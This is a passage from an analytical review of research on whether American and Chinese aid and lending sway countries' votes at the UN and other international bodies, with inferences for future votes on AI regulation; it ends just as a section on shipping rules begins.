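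They then estimated how likely the United States was to punish or reward different kinds of recipient, and whether recipients voted as though they expected to be punished or rewarded. The table gives their estimates for otherwise typical countries.

| American vote | Recipient | Chance of punishment if it opposes the US | Chance of reward if it agrees | Chance that it votes with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
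| No | Autocracy | 2.8% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| No | Mixed regime | 4.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| No | Democracy | 7.8% | 13.7% | 9.7% |
| Yes | Autocracy | 6.1% | 2.5% | 88.2% |
| Yes | Mixed regime | 10.1% | 5.4% | 96.3% |
| Yes | Democracy | 16.1% | 11.1% | 99.4% |

The United States voted no on almost three quarters of the important votes. On those votes, democracies backed it less often than mixed regimes did, although they had a better chance of a reward. Carter and Stone take this as a sign that voters in these democracies dislike American policy and that their leaders gain from opposing it in public. When the United States voted yes, the risk of losing aid was about twice as high as when it voted no, and democracies nearly always voted with it. A model in which recipients anticipate the American response predicted democracies' votes significantly better than one in which they do not.

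Carter and Stone count an abstention as support for the United States, because American diplomats often work hard to obtain one, but they report that counting abstentions as opposition makes little difference to their results. A more serious weakness is that each country has one aid figure a year but several important votes, so nobody can tell which vote, if any, Washington was punishing. To check whether this affected their results, Carter and Stone kept one randomly chosen vote per country per year, and the main results held.

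A large unexpected cut in aid may also have nothing to do with the UN. In Pakistan, one of the main examples, American aid departed sharply from the forecast in nine of eleven democratic years and only one of seven autocratic years. But Washington suspended most aid to Pakistan in 1990 over its nuclear weapons programme, and several important votes in the mid-1990s condemned nuclear testing. The programme could explain both Pakistan's votes against the United States and the aid cut.

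Carter and Stone estimate that a typical country that opposed the United States had a 2.6% chance of punishment between 1985 and 1989, and a 6.3% chance between 1990 and 2001. The increase came just as Congress removed the formal link between aid and votes, so the practice may never have depended on the law. Carter and Stone suggest that rivalry with the Soviet Union had made Washington reluctant to punish its allies, and that this reluctance ended when the rivalry did. If so, competition with China may have brought some of that reluctance back.

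Schaefer and Kim think the link between aid and votes has almost disappeared since 1990. They calculate that 27 of the 30 largest recipients of American aid between 2020 and 2022 voted against the United States on most contested resolutions. Aid may still buy some votes, because these countries might have opposed the United States even more often without it. Many of them are probably also the strategically important countries that Carter and Stone expect Washington to leave alone.

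### Company rather than outcomes

American pressure did not affect whether important resolutions passed, even if it changed some votes. Carter and Stone built their model on the observation that all the important resolutions passed comfortably, even though the United States opposed most of them. They conclude that Washington was buying votes to look less isolated and to give its position more legitimacy.

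This fits the theory that it takes less to win a country's vote when that vote is unlikely to change the result. It also limits what we can learn about AI from the results, because the committee vote on the Russian draft in November 2026 was closer than the lopsided votes in Carter and Stone's data. The same pressure could matter more in a closer vote, but this is an inference from the vote count.

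### The reply to Carter and Stone

Chiou and colleagues re-estimated Carter and Stone's model and found that some of the key findings were probably due to misspecification, meaning wrong assumptions in the model. Carter and Stone assume that, after accounting for factors such as trade, alliances and type of government, the unmeasured influences on a country's vote are unrelated to the unmeasured influences on American decisions about its aid. That is a strong assumption, because private talks about a military base, for example, could lead a government to vote more helpfully and also bring it more aid.

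When Chiou and colleagues allowed for hidden influences of this kind, democracies no longer appeared necessarily more susceptible to American punishment, and the effect of a government's left-right politics became more complicated. Following Woo and Chung, they also object that Carter and Stone's model lets the United States respond to a hostile vote only by punishing the country or doing nothing. In the data that Chiou and colleagues rebuilt, large increases in aid after hostile votes were fairly common, as Woo and Chung's theory of inducements would predict.

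Their paper is a January 2020 conference draft that they labelled incomplete, with preliminary results. It casts more doubt on the claim that democracies are easier to threaten than on the general idea that American aid affects votes. The gap between 41% and 29% comes from a simple count, so the criticism doesn't affect it, but the explanation for the gap is now uncertain.

Evidence from changes of leader avoids some of these problems. A 2013 study by Dreher and Jensen, described in Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, found that countries often move towards the United States on important votes after a new leader takes office, and much less on other votes. A leader who simply liked the United States should move on both, so the pattern suggests that new leaders are trying to repair relations on the votes Washington watches. But it might also reflect their convictions,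 since important votes are often divisive and convictions might show most clearly on divisive questions.

### Absences and amended votes

Carter and Stone leave out every vote that a recipient missed, so their data omit any success Washington had in pressing a hostile government to stay away. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* gives an average absence rate of 8% for that year. The department's staff consider absences often political and now give them half a point, the same as an abstention.

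Some absences are accidental or reflect a country's poverty. A former member of the American delegation told Kilby about a Pacific island country whose delegate in the 1980s was a dentist near New York and voted when his appointments allowed. To separate strategic absences from these, Morse and Coggins (2024) look for states that missed one vote but cast another on the same day. According to Heraty and Kilby's summary, strategic absences are more common when major powers take opposite sides. A government that misses a vote, unlike one that abstains, does not declare itself neutral, so each side can suppose that the missing delegate would have voted with it.

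Heraty and Kilby's draft, which examines over a million individual votes cast between 1960 and 2024, reaches different results from Morse and Coggins's. It finds that states are less likely to miss a vote, and more likely to abstain, when the United States marks the vote as important or takes a different side from China or Russia. Part of the difference may arise because Heraty and Kilby count accidental absences and Morse and Coggins do not. States that want to avoid taking a side while a donor is watching may therefore abstain more often than they stay away.

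Since 1954, a delegation has been able to tell the UN Secretariat after a vote that it meant to vote differently. The meeting record then includes the correction, but the official result stays the same. In December 2024, the United States voted for a paragraph in a resolution on the effects of nuclear war and later reported that it had meant to vote no.

Heraty and Kilby count about 5,900 amended votes, roughly 0.5% of the total. Three quarters began as absences, and 90% of those became a yes. Many are probably honest corrections, because delegates sometimes face dozens of votes in an afternoon. But states amend more often when they have departed from the group of countries they usually vote with, and they are about twice as likely to amend a strategic absence as any other absence.

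A government could try to please both Washington and its usual allies by missing a vote that Washington cares about and later amending the record to show that it had meant to vote with its allies. The State Department's annual report uses the original votes, so the absence would still count there. Heraty and Kilby find little sign that this tactic is common, since states are less likely to amend an absence on an important vote. Earlier datasets did not consistently separate original from amended votes, but amendments are so few that the effect on a country's overall alignment score or ideal point should be small.

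### American aid since 2025

None of these estimates covers the period after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Kamanga notes that the administration has cancelled more than 80% of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency, and has signalled that the remaining aid will follow foreign policy more closely. *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, which the Council on Foreign Relations updated in September 2026, describes cuts to American funding for the UN and withdrawals from some of its major agencies. Kenny and Collinson's *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* reports that other international organisations also lost American funding, though a few small ones kept theirs.

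These changes probably weaken threats to cut aid more than promises of new aid. A government that has lost its aid programmes has less to fear from voting against the United States. If the cuts fell on friends and opponents alike, governments will also have learned that voting with the United States offers little protection. But the remaining aid is scarcer, and officials may have more freedom to direct it towards countries that cooperate. A promise of new money could then have more influence than before, particularly in a country with few other donors. These are inferences from theory, as nobody has yet measured how votes have responded.

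Measuring how countries respond to the aid cuts will be difficult because the United States has changed its own voting. It voted against 54% of the resolutions that went to a vote in 2024, and in 2025 it voted against 90%, according to News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). Under the State Department's method, a country that voted yes on every resolution would have scored about 40% agreement with the United States in 2024 and 10% at most in 2025. A researcher who looked only at these scores might conclude that the aid cuts had turned countries against Washington. Schaefer and Kim found a milder version of this problem over the past four decades, with average agreement about ten percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones.

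The formal link between aid and votes remains weak. The State Department still publishes its report on countries' voting, although the edition covering 2024 was due by the end of March 2025 and is dated 11 July, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. A broader foreign affairs bill introduced in September 2025 includes a section on another report on the subject (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The *United Nations Voting Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a House bill from February 2025, would prohibit aid to countries that oppose the United States at the UN. The Senate version sets the threshold at 50% agreement with the United States in the most recent Assembly session, according to Congress.wiki's *United Nations Voting Accountability Act of 2025*. It covers military aid and money sent through international organisations, and allows an exemption only after a fundamental change in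 a country's leadership and policy. Neither bill appears to have become law.

A rule that required aid recipients to vote with the United States at least 50% of the time would leave little room for bargaining. The average country agreed with the United States 46% of the time in 2024, and after American voting changed in 2025, hardly any country that depends on aid could expect to reach 50%. A government that cannot reach the threshold has no reason to change its vote on any one resolution, including one on AI. If officials used the State Department's scoring, the safest course for a poor country would be to miss every vote, which would give it a score of exactly 50%.

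## Statistical studies of Chinese finance and General Assembly votes

Unlike the United States, China does not publish how much it commits to each country or project, so researchers have had to estimate the amounts. Early estimates varied widely. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) lists 15 published estimates of Chinese development finance for Africa, which range from less than half a million dollars a year to almost $18 billion.

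### How AidData counts Chinese money

Several of the studies below use a database from AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Its researchers collect public reports of Chinese projects, mostly in Chinese and English, and record the lender, recipient, sum and terms of each. Their first African dataset had 2,647 projects. *Contesting Influence* (Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro, 2026) uses a release with 20,985 projects in 165 countries between 2000 and 2021.

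AidData then applies Western donors' definitions. A project counts as ODA if its main aim is development and at least a quarter of its value is in effect a gift. A loan of $100 million passes the second test if the repayments are worth $75 million or less in today's money. AidData classes other state finance as other official flows. It labels a project vague when the reports leave out the interest rate or the purpose. Dreher and colleagues add the vague projects to other official flows, which they resemble in size, sector and lender.

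The database has large gaps. In the African data, 41% of projects have no recorded value. The database gives a value for 91% of loans but only 9% of scholarships and training courses. Governments also offer AI training, and a dollar total would miss much of it. Chen, in *Strategies of a Rising Power*, a 2025 article in the British Journal of Political Science, notes that nearly all the projects without a named recipient came from Chinese government agencies, and suspects that Beijing hides money it uses for political ends.

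Debt figures have similar problems. Durif and colleagues cite an estimate that official statistics may omit half of what some governments owe China. Random errors usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, but if the missing loans went mainly to governments friendly to China, the error could bias a result in either direction.

### Grants follow politics and commercial loans follow trade

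Dreher and colleagues expected China to use grants and loans differently. A government values a grant more than a loan of the same size that it must repay with interest, so a grant should buy a bigger favour. The ministries that conduct Chinese diplomacy also have a direct say over grants, while state banks, which expect repayment, make most of the loans.

The African data mostly supported this. A country whose voting similarity to China was 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, received about 51% more in grants the following year. Commercial finance rose by about 0.7% for each 1% of extra trade with China, and oil producers received far more of it than other countries but no more ODA.

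Recognition of Taiwan mattered more than anything else to how much Chinese finance a country received. Countries that did not recognise Taiwan received about 29 times as much as countries that did. The ratio is so large partly because many of the figures are zero. Burkina Faso, the Gambia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Swaziland, which all recognised Taiwan, got nothing from China between 2000 and 2011. Chad got nothing until it restored relations with Beijing in August 2006. There were exceptions, such as a bridge that China supported in Senegal in 2004, when Senegal still recognised Taiwan.

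AidData's *Reflections on this week’s coverage in The Economist* describes a strong positive relationship between Chinese ODA and voting with China. This does not prove that aid buys votes, because Dreher and colleagues use the previous year's votes to predict aid. Their main results also compare different countries, so China may have been rewarding countries that were already friendly.

### Which Chinese lender pays

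Chen thinks the division between ODA and other official flows hides a more important difference in who provides the money. The mostly Western governments of the Development Assistance Committee created this division to report their own aid, and China does not use it. Of the Chinese finance from 2000 to 2017 that AidData counts as ODA, government bodies supplied only 44%, and state banks supplied most of the rest.

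Adding up Chen's regional figures for that period shows how little of the total comes from the government directly:

| Lender | Commitments, 2000–2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies (ministries, the army, local governments) | $34 billion | 4% |
| Policy banks, which support Chinese business abroad | $653 billion | 79% |
| Commercial state banks | $140 billion | 17% |

To find out which lenders let politics influence their lending, Chen looked at countries that chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the African Union. The chair sets much of the agenda and speaks for its members. The post rotates every year, alphabetically in ASEAN and among five regions in the African Union, so China normally cannot give it to a friendly country. The African Union does choose which country from the designated region will serve, so politics can have some influence there.

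In the years when a country held the chair, its government received about seven times more from Chinese government agencies than in other years. For the average package of about $12 million, that is an extra $90 million. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that allows for anything from slightly less than double the usual amount to nearly forty times as much. But the money did not rise in the years before a country took the chair, and the result held when Chen excluded Ethiopia and Laos, which received unusually large sums as chairs.

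Chinese banks did not follow this pattern to a statistically detectable degree. The estimate for the policy banks was positive and quite large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Chen compared the lenders directly, in a narrower sample, government agencies responded significantly more than the banks. Temporary members of the UN Security Council received no significant increase in finance from any Chinese source. Chen concludes that China deliberately seeks influence in regional bodies.

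Chen measured money but not whether the chairs did anything in return. The clearest example of a possible return is from July 2012, when Cambodia chaired ASEAN and blocked a joint statement because Vietnam and the Philippines wanted it to criticise China's conduct in the South China Sea. It was the first time in 45 years that ASEAN had failed to agree a statement. Two months later China pledged Cambodia more than $500 million in loans and grants and thanked it for its role as chair.

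Regressions that match each country's money to its own votes would miss any influence of this kind on AI rules. For example, if a regional body agreed on a common position on an AI text, money for its chair might affect the votes of a dozen countries that had received nothing extra.

Chen's other paper, *Decentralized Economic Statecraft* (2025), makes deliberate vote buying look less likely. Chen argues that provincial governors, not leaders in Beijing, allocate most Chinese aid and use it to win contracts for local companies. The resulting profits and tax revenue help a governor's chances of promotion. Governors become ineligible for national posts at 63, so one who starts a five-year term at 58 can still hope for promotion at the end of it, but one who starts at 59 cannot. Provinces with governors just young enough for promotion committed roughly ten times as much aid a year as provinces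 with governors just too old.

A provincial governor looking for construction contracts has little reason to care how the borrower votes in the General Assembly. Chen suggests that this is why so much Chinese spending has produced so little political influence. This explanation doesn't fit well with the finding about regional chairs, since Chen counts provincial governments among the agencies that become more generous. Perhaps governors choose most of the projects and Beijing intervenes for the few governments that matter to it in a given year, but neither paper tests this.

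### Four studies of votes

Dreher and colleagues, like Chen, explain where the money goes. Four other studies examine what happens to votes, and their results conflict. They are Räss, Ren and Wagner's *Hidden Strings Attached?* (2022), Brazys and Dukalskis's *Canary in the coal mine?* (2017), and the studies by Durif and colleagues and by Steinwand, whose methods are described above.

| Study | Countries | Money studied | Change in voting |
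|---|---|---|---|
| Räss and colleagues | Recipients of Chinese finance | Commercially oriented finance | Democracies move towards China, autocracies do not |
| Brazys and Dukalskis | African countries | Aid | No significant change |
| Durif and colleagues | 47 African countries, 2000–2020 | State loans | Small move away from China |
| Steinwand | 26 low-income countries, 1990–2020 | Missed payments by countries that owe mostly China | Move towards the West |

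Räss and colleagues' result is surprising because commercial finance seems to follow trade and oil. But money can change votes even if the lender did not choose the borrower for its politics. In one respect, the result is better evidence than a similar result for grants would be, because China is less likely to have made commercial loans as a reward for votes.

The finding about democracies resembles Carter and Stone's for American aid. They explain theirs by arguing that Washington can threaten democracies more credibly than autocracies, but this does not obviously apply to a Chinese bank. Elected leaders may gain more from a new road or power station, and so have more to lose by offending the lender. Alternatively, autocracies may already have voted so much like China that they had little room to move closer.

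Brazys and Dukalskis used only resolutions that recur in the Assembly, which make up about half of all votes. A change in the agenda therefore cannot explain why a country votes differently on the same text in different years. They conclude that China used diplomatic and economic means to bring countries closer to its positions, and they found that trade was among the economic ties that mattered. They also discuss four countries, including Uzbekistan and South Africa, that moved substantially towards China on questions such as sovereignty and human rights.

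Their result for aid comes from a side test on African countries, reported in a footnote. The test used few countries and patchy figures, so it could easily have missed a real effect and is weak evidence that aid does nothing. They also found no link between voting and the share of a country's exports that goes to China, although trade in general did matter. Dependence on the Chinese market may therefore matter less than regular commercial contact.

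### Whether loans cost China votes in Africa

Durif and colleagues estimate that borrowing more from China makes African countries less likely to vote with it. They scored how closely each country voted with China across 1,630 General Assembly resolutions and compared the scores with the loans each country received. An extra $500 million in loans in one year lowered a country's score by an estimated 0.03 or so on a scale from 0 to 1. The Assembly held about 78 votes a year in their data, so this would be roughly two votes a year if the score works like a simple share of matching votes.

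The result is statistically significant only for a smoothed version of the score, which averages the year of the loan with the year before and the year after. With each year's actual score, the estimate is about the same size but not significant. The smoothed score includes votes from the year before the loan, which the loan cannot have changed. Overlapping averages also tend to make an estimate look more certain than it is.

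The larger problem is the instrument, the ratio of a country's Chinese debt to its GDP, which is supposed to affect votes only through new loans. Yet Durif and colleagues themselves theorize that a heavy debt burden damages relations with China, which means the ratio affects votes directly. Dividing by GDP adds another problem. When oil prices fall, an oil exporter's GDP shrinks and its debt ratio rises, and the government may change its foreign policy for reasons unrelated to Chinese loans.

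To check the result, Durif and colleagues replaced loans with the debt ratio in the equation and found that each extra percentage point lowered the score by 0.002. This check is not independent, because multiplying the effect of the ratio on loans (0.0389) by the estimated effect of loans on votes (−0.0513) gives the same −0.002. Both results therefore reflect a single finding, that African countries agreed with China slightly less when their debts to it were higher.

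That could be a coincidence of timing. Africa's debt to China rose from less than 1% of its GDP in 2007 to almost 5% in 2019. Agreement with China fell over much of the same period, and fell most between 2014 and 2016. Durif and colleagues attribute that drop largely to the changing mix of resolutions. Yet their model, unlike Kamanga's, does not account for changes that affected all the countries in a given year.

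In the study by Durif and colleagues, China's ten largest African borrowers agreed with it more as their debts grew, while the ten countries most exposed to Chinese debt agreed with it less. The largest borrowers owed China about 3% of GDP on average, compared with 6% for the most exposed, and Durif and colleagues take this to mean that loans do not reduce agreement with China while the debt remains manageable. That is possible, but the estimate for the most exposed group was not statistically significant. The study shows that lending did not reliably win African votes for China, but it is weak evidence that lending lost them.

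### When borrowers fall behind

Steinwand studies how a government's votes change when it defaults on its debt. A country in default usually needs help from the IMF and Western creditors, so Steinwand expected countries that owed mostly China to start voting more like the West. Where a country owes similar amounts to China and the West, the two sides' influence should roughly cancel out, as in the common agency model, and default should make little difference to its votes.

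For each year, Steinwand calculates α, the share of a country's debt to China in its combined debt to China, the Paris Club and the main development banks. A measure called tilt is zero if this share is half or less. Above half, it is

tilt = 1 − √(α(1 − α)) / 0.5

The tilt is 0.4 if China holds 90% of the debt and 1 if it holds all of it. The model predicts a country's ideal point from its ideal point the year before, its arrears (missed payments), its tilt, and the product of arrears and tilt. It also removes fixed differences between countries and changes common to all of them in a given year.

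Steinwand's typical China-heavy debtor has a tilt of 0.11, meaning China holds about 73% of its debt. If its arrears rise by $69.3 million, its ideal point moves 0.31 units towards the West, or 7.1% of the distance between China and the United States in 2020. Countries that owe mostly Western creditors hardly move.

Steinwand writes that for a country that owes all its debt to China, an extra $1 million in arrears moves its ideal point by 0.38 units. This looks like an error for 0.038, the figure given in the appendix and implied by the regression. At 0.38 units per $1 million, arrears of less than $12 million would move a country all the way from China's position to that of the United States.

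Even the smaller figure becomes implausible at the extremes. Under the model, $69.3 million of arrears would move a country that owed all its debt to China by about 2.7 units, but the full range of positions in Steinwand's data, across 26 countries and 30 years, is only about 2.5 units. The relationship cannot stay linear that far, which also makes the estimate for the typical debtor less certain.

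Few countries in the data owe money mainly to China. The average tilt is only 0.041, and a handful of countries may be responsible for the result. The effect is also smaller and less statistically certain when Steinwand measures exposure by the share of debt owed to China instead of the tilt. The same rise in arrears would then move the typical debtor by only about 0.08 units, or 2% of the way.

The simple averages show the same pattern, but the differences are much smaller. Among countries with an above-average tilt toward Chinese credit, those with high arrears had an average ideal point of -0.36 and those with low arrears -0.42. Both groups were closer to the West than countries that leaned less on Chinese credit, which averaged about -0.57. If Chinese loans simply bought votes, one would expect the countries that leaned more on them to be further from the West, although the data go back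 to 1990, long before China was a large lender.

Steinwand also used an instrumental variable for arrears, which combined the strength of the dollar and American interest rates with the share of each country's debt in dollars. The estimated effect was larger but less precise, and it may be misleading because the instrument predicted arrears only weakly. Steinwand's other tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would need a fairly strong influence to account for the result.

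The direction of the effect is credible because there is a clear reason for it and the method rules out several other explanations, but the 7.1% figure is rough. Steinwand's result suggests that, on AI, a government in default would have more reason to please Western creditors than to please Beijing. But an ideal point reflects votes on every subject before the Assembly, and creditors may not care about a resolution on AI.

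### How the United States responds

All four studies face the difficulty that countries receiving Chinese money also receive money from others. Caiazzo and colleagues studied American aid between 2000 and 2019 and found that when China commits 1% more to a country, the United States commits about 0.33% more. If China raised its commitments by 10% to a country already receiving $100 million a year from the United States, the United States would add about $3.3 million.

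Caiazzo and colleagues found no relationship between Chinese and American aid when they compared each recipient country with itself over time. They found one only when they used an instrumental variable. When China produces more steel, cement, glass, iron and aluminium than usual, it looks for construction projects abroad that will use them. Countries that recognise Taiwan benefit less from this than others, so the researchers compared how American aid changed in the two groups when Chinese factories were overproducing.

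Their estimate depends heavily on countries whose relations with Taiwan were in doubt, and may not apply to a country whose position was never in question. Fifteen countries changed sides during the period, and all but one dropped Taiwan. Caiazzo and colleagues also accept that both powers may sometimes be responding to the same need, such as a disaster or an economic crisis. But the American response was stronger where the United States sold more goods or had closer political ties. After Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, it was also stronger in years when the two powers disagreed more on important votes. Shared concern for a country's development would not obviously produce that pattern.

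If Washington matches part of what China spends, a study of Chinese money alone may find no effect on votes even though both donors are influencing the recipient. Chinese money could also weaken Western influence over a government without winning its vote. Caiazzo and colleagues cite research which found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans in African countries that also borrowed from China, and that governments receiving Chinese aid complied less with the Bank's conditions.

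The American estimates stop in 2019. Since the aid cuts that began in 2025, the United States may no longer match Chinese spending, but no study has tested this.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure both voting and finance in different ways. Agreement scores change when the agenda changes. Ideal point estimates correct for much of this, and comparing votes on repeated resolutions avoids it. Loan counts, debt ratios and missed payments also describe different stages of a borrower's relationship with its lender. A government may be grateful when the money arrives, resentful while it repays, and desperate for help from elsewhere when it cannot repay. Räss and colleagues' positive result and the shift towards the West that Steinwand found may therefore both be right.

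Who provides the money also matters. In Africa, government agencies provide mainly grants and cheap loans, the only kind of finance in which Dreher and colleagues found political motives. In Southeast Asia, the same agencies lend more on commercial terms, and Chen cites a 2023 study which found that both kinds of finance rose when a country chaired ASEAN. Some earlier researchers found that Security Council members received more Chinese money and others found that they received less, while Chen found no difference. A study that combines all the lenders mostly measures the banks' lending, because the banks provide almost all the money.

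A government that switches diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing usually receives more Chinese finance, and it may also change its UN votes because it has chosen a new partner. A researcher who ignored the switch would attribute the change in votes to the money. Caiazzo and colleagues found that Chinese finance tended to rise in the years before a country dropped Taiwan and then level off, which looks more like an inducement than a reward. This is the best evidence that Chinese money can help to buy a diplomatic decision, but recognition matters far more to Beijing than an ordinary Assembly vote does.

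Trade also makes the effect of Chinese loans hard to isolate, because commercial loans tend to go to China's trading partners. Durif and colleagues cite several studies which found that countries that trade more with China, or sell it more natural resources, also vote with it more. Some of the influence that people attribute to Chinese loans may therefore come from exporters who want to keep China as a customer. Trade between China and Africa reached $200 billion in 2015 alone, more than the roughly $180 billion that African governments borrowed from China in two decades.

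China may also have few votes left to buy. Between 1971 and 2020, African countries' average agreement score was 0.66 with China, 0.36 with France and 0.17 with the United States. If most African governments would support a Chinese position on AI anyway, Chinese money could not have much effect on the vote.

None of the studies of votes covers the years since 2020. China's share of new lending to African governments rose from 5% in 2000 to 40% in 2016, then fell to 2% in 2020. China promised further large packages in 2021 and 2024, but with fewer projects, and part of the money was to go through African banks instead of directly to governments. Many governments that will vote on AI are now repaying loans from the boom years. They may care more about easier repayment terms than about new railways, and estimates from the boom cannot show what a government would do in return for such terms.

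## Evidence from bodies whose votes decide outcomes

The studies so far concern the General Assembly, where few votes bind anyone. Donors and recipients may behave differently when a vote has legal force. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise a war. The International Whaling Commission limits how many whales its members may catch, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, writes rules that ships must meet to trade. Critics have accused governments of using money or threats to win votes in all three. None of them regulates AI, so any lesson about AI votes is drawn by analogy.

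### A seat on the Security Council as an experiment

A researcher testing whether votes attract money would ideally give randomly chosen countries an important vote, take it away later, and track their aid. Economists call the Security Council a natural experiment because its rotating membership comes close to this. Five of its 15 members are permanent and can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects five of the other ten each year, for two-year terms.

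These elections are not random, since regional powers such as Brazil and Japan serve more often than Laos or Paraguay, and some governments run expensive campaigns. But Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, point out that a member cannot control when it leaves, because the UN Charter forbids immediate re-election. A member also cannot choose which crises happen during its term. Governments usually start campaigning years in advance, so Angola and Cameroon could not have known that they would be members during the argument over invading Iraq.

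Kuziemko and Werker studied aid to developing countries from the United States between 1946 and 2001, and from UN agencies between 1960 and 2001. They compared each country with itself over time and removed worldwide and regional trends. American aid was 59% higher while a country held a seat on the UN Security Council. The average country received about $26 million a year from the United States, in 1996 dollars, so a rise of that size would be worth roughly $16 million a year. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is consistent with anything from no rise to about 155%. UN aid was 8% higher, which could easily be chance.

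They also estimated aid year by year. The table converts their results into percentage differences from a country's usual aid.

| Year | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year of term | +55% | +10% |
| Second year of term | +104% | +19% |
| First year after term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after term | +16% | +4% |

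Most of these figures are too uncertain to mean much individually, and the clearest is the American one for the second year of the term. The overall pattern is more informative. If a seat helped a poor country draw attention to its needs, its aid should have stayed high afterwards. If the country's growing importance won it both the seat and the aid, aid should have started rising before the election and should not have fallen back so soon after the term.

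Kuziemko and Werker then ranked years by the number of New York Times articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest articles. In the third with the most, they received nearly 170% more, or about 110% more in an estimate that uses a smaller sample and accounts for each country's income. Since members could not choose which years they served, this is the best evidence in the paper that the vote itself attracted the money.

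UN aid to members also rose by about 53% in the busiest years. The rise seems to come mainly from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence.

Many countries received no American aid in some years, and Kuziemko and Werker treated those zeros as one dollar so that they could take logarithms. This choice calls for some caution because a move from nothing to a modest grant then counts as an enormous percentage rise. Their main results held when they left the zeros out.

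Donors may have reasons to pay elected members of the Security Council even though those members have little voting power. By one index that Kuziemko and Werker cite, each permanent member holds 19.6% of the Council's power and each elected member less than 0.2%, so a donor interested only in pivotal votes would mostly ignore the elected members. But a resolution needs nine votes, so even five united permanent members must win over four elected ones. The United States may also value support that it doesn't strictly need, as Carter and Stone concluded about the General Assembly. *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby, 2025) cites research showing that Council backing for American military action can make the president significantly more popular at home.

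Kuziemko and Werker measured aid, not votes, so they cannot show that any country voted differently. Aid also rose in the year of the election, before most new members had cast a vote. This increase could be a payment in advance or just an effort to build good relations. Money may also help countries win seats. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, a study published in December 2025, reports that states that give more aid are more likely to be elected.

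### Whether the money followed the votes

According to Foncillas and colleagues, two 2009 studies by Dreher and others, including Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland's work on the World Bank, found that the Bank and the IMF also lend more to elected members. A 2022 study by Dreher and others compared the money with Council votes and found that extra American aid, and easier access to the IMF and the World Bank, went only to members that voted with the United States.

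The channel used to reward votes depended on the recipient. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, an earlier working paper on the same question, uses Council votes from 1960 to 2015. It argues that a government pays openly when its own public likes the recipient, and hides the payment by sending it through an international organisation when the public doesn't. Political scientists call this the "dirty work" hypothesis. In the 2022 study, American allies that voted with Washington received more American aid but no better treatment from the IMF or the World Bank. Other countries that voted with Washington received better treatment from the IMF and the World Bank but no more American aid.

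Foncillas and colleagues add domestic politics to this explanation. The US Congress must approve bilateral aid, so a president whose party controls Congress can reward allies directly. This is harder when the opposition controls part of Congress and can hold hearings about payments to unpopular governments. They therefore expected votes to be rewarded in only two ways, with American aid to allies when one party controls the presidency and Congress, and with World Bank loans to other countries when power is divided. Their draft results match both predictions.

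The recipient may want secrecy too. Accepting money from an unpopular donor can reduce a government's support at home, which makes selling its vote less attractive. A World Bank loan arouses less suspicion. Foncillas and colleagues mention that Indian politicians and voters are wary of borrowing from China but much less wary of borrowing from the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. A study of AI votes that counted only money passing directly between governments could therefore miss some payments.

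These studies come closer to showing vote buying than Kuziemko and Werker's, because the reward depended on the vote. They cannot rule out that Washington was rewarding governments that would have voted with it anyway. *U.S. Power Politics and the United Nations*, a case study of the Council's votes on the breakup of Yugoslavia, found no evidence that Washington used bilateral aid to buy votes, and only some signs that it used multilateral aid. Weaker members apparently learned to extract money by keeping their voting intentions uncertain, much as Luongo's theory of feigned neutrality predicts.

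The pattern may also be mainly American. Chen found no significant rise in Chinese finance for Council members.

On this evidence, a temporary seat on a small, powerful body attracts money, and attracts more when the public is watching. If governments gave such a body authority over AI, its elected members could probably expect offers of money. Researchers cannot apply this method to AI votes in the General Assembly, because every state always has a vote there and nobody can compare its aid with and without one.

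### Buying members of the whaling commission

Any government can join the International Whaling Commission by adhering to the 1946 whaling treaty, even if it has no whalers or no coast. A vote buyer can therefore recruit new voters instead of persuading existing ones, which is not possible in the General Assembly, where nearly every state is already a member. Environmental groups have long accused Japan of using fisheries aid to bring small Caribbean, Pacific and West African states into the commission as pro-whaling members. Japan has denied buying votes.

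Eldar chose the International Whaling Commission as a case study because of the solid evidence of vote trading there. Most countries care little about whaling, so by Eldar's reasoning they have a strong incentive to sell their votes. But an island state that lives from fishing may vote with Japan because it dislikes international bans on catching sea animals, even if it also receives Japanese fisheries aid.

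The aid did not change the catch rules. The commission voted in 1982 to ban commercial whaling, and lifting the ban takes three quarters of the votes cast for or against. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal effect. Changing the rules would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling lost by 41 to 27. Japan left the commission the following year with the ban still in force.

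The three-quarters rule also worked in Japan's favour. Japan's opponents several times won a majority for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, but they never reached three quarters while Japan was a member. Japan's supporters were too few to repeal a rule but numerous enough to block a new one. If binding AI rules needed a similar majority, buying just over a quarter of the votes would be enough to block a safety provision, but repealing one already in force would take three quarters.

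The comparison with the whaling commission is limited because most of its members lose nothing if the catch rules change. AI will affect nearly every country, so governments would probably ask for more aid or finance in return for a binding vote on it.

One of the clearest cases of outside pressure over whaling was a threat, not a payment. Japan lodged a formal objection that would have exempted it from the ban, but agreed to withdraw the objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters.

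### The vote to postpone the shipping rules

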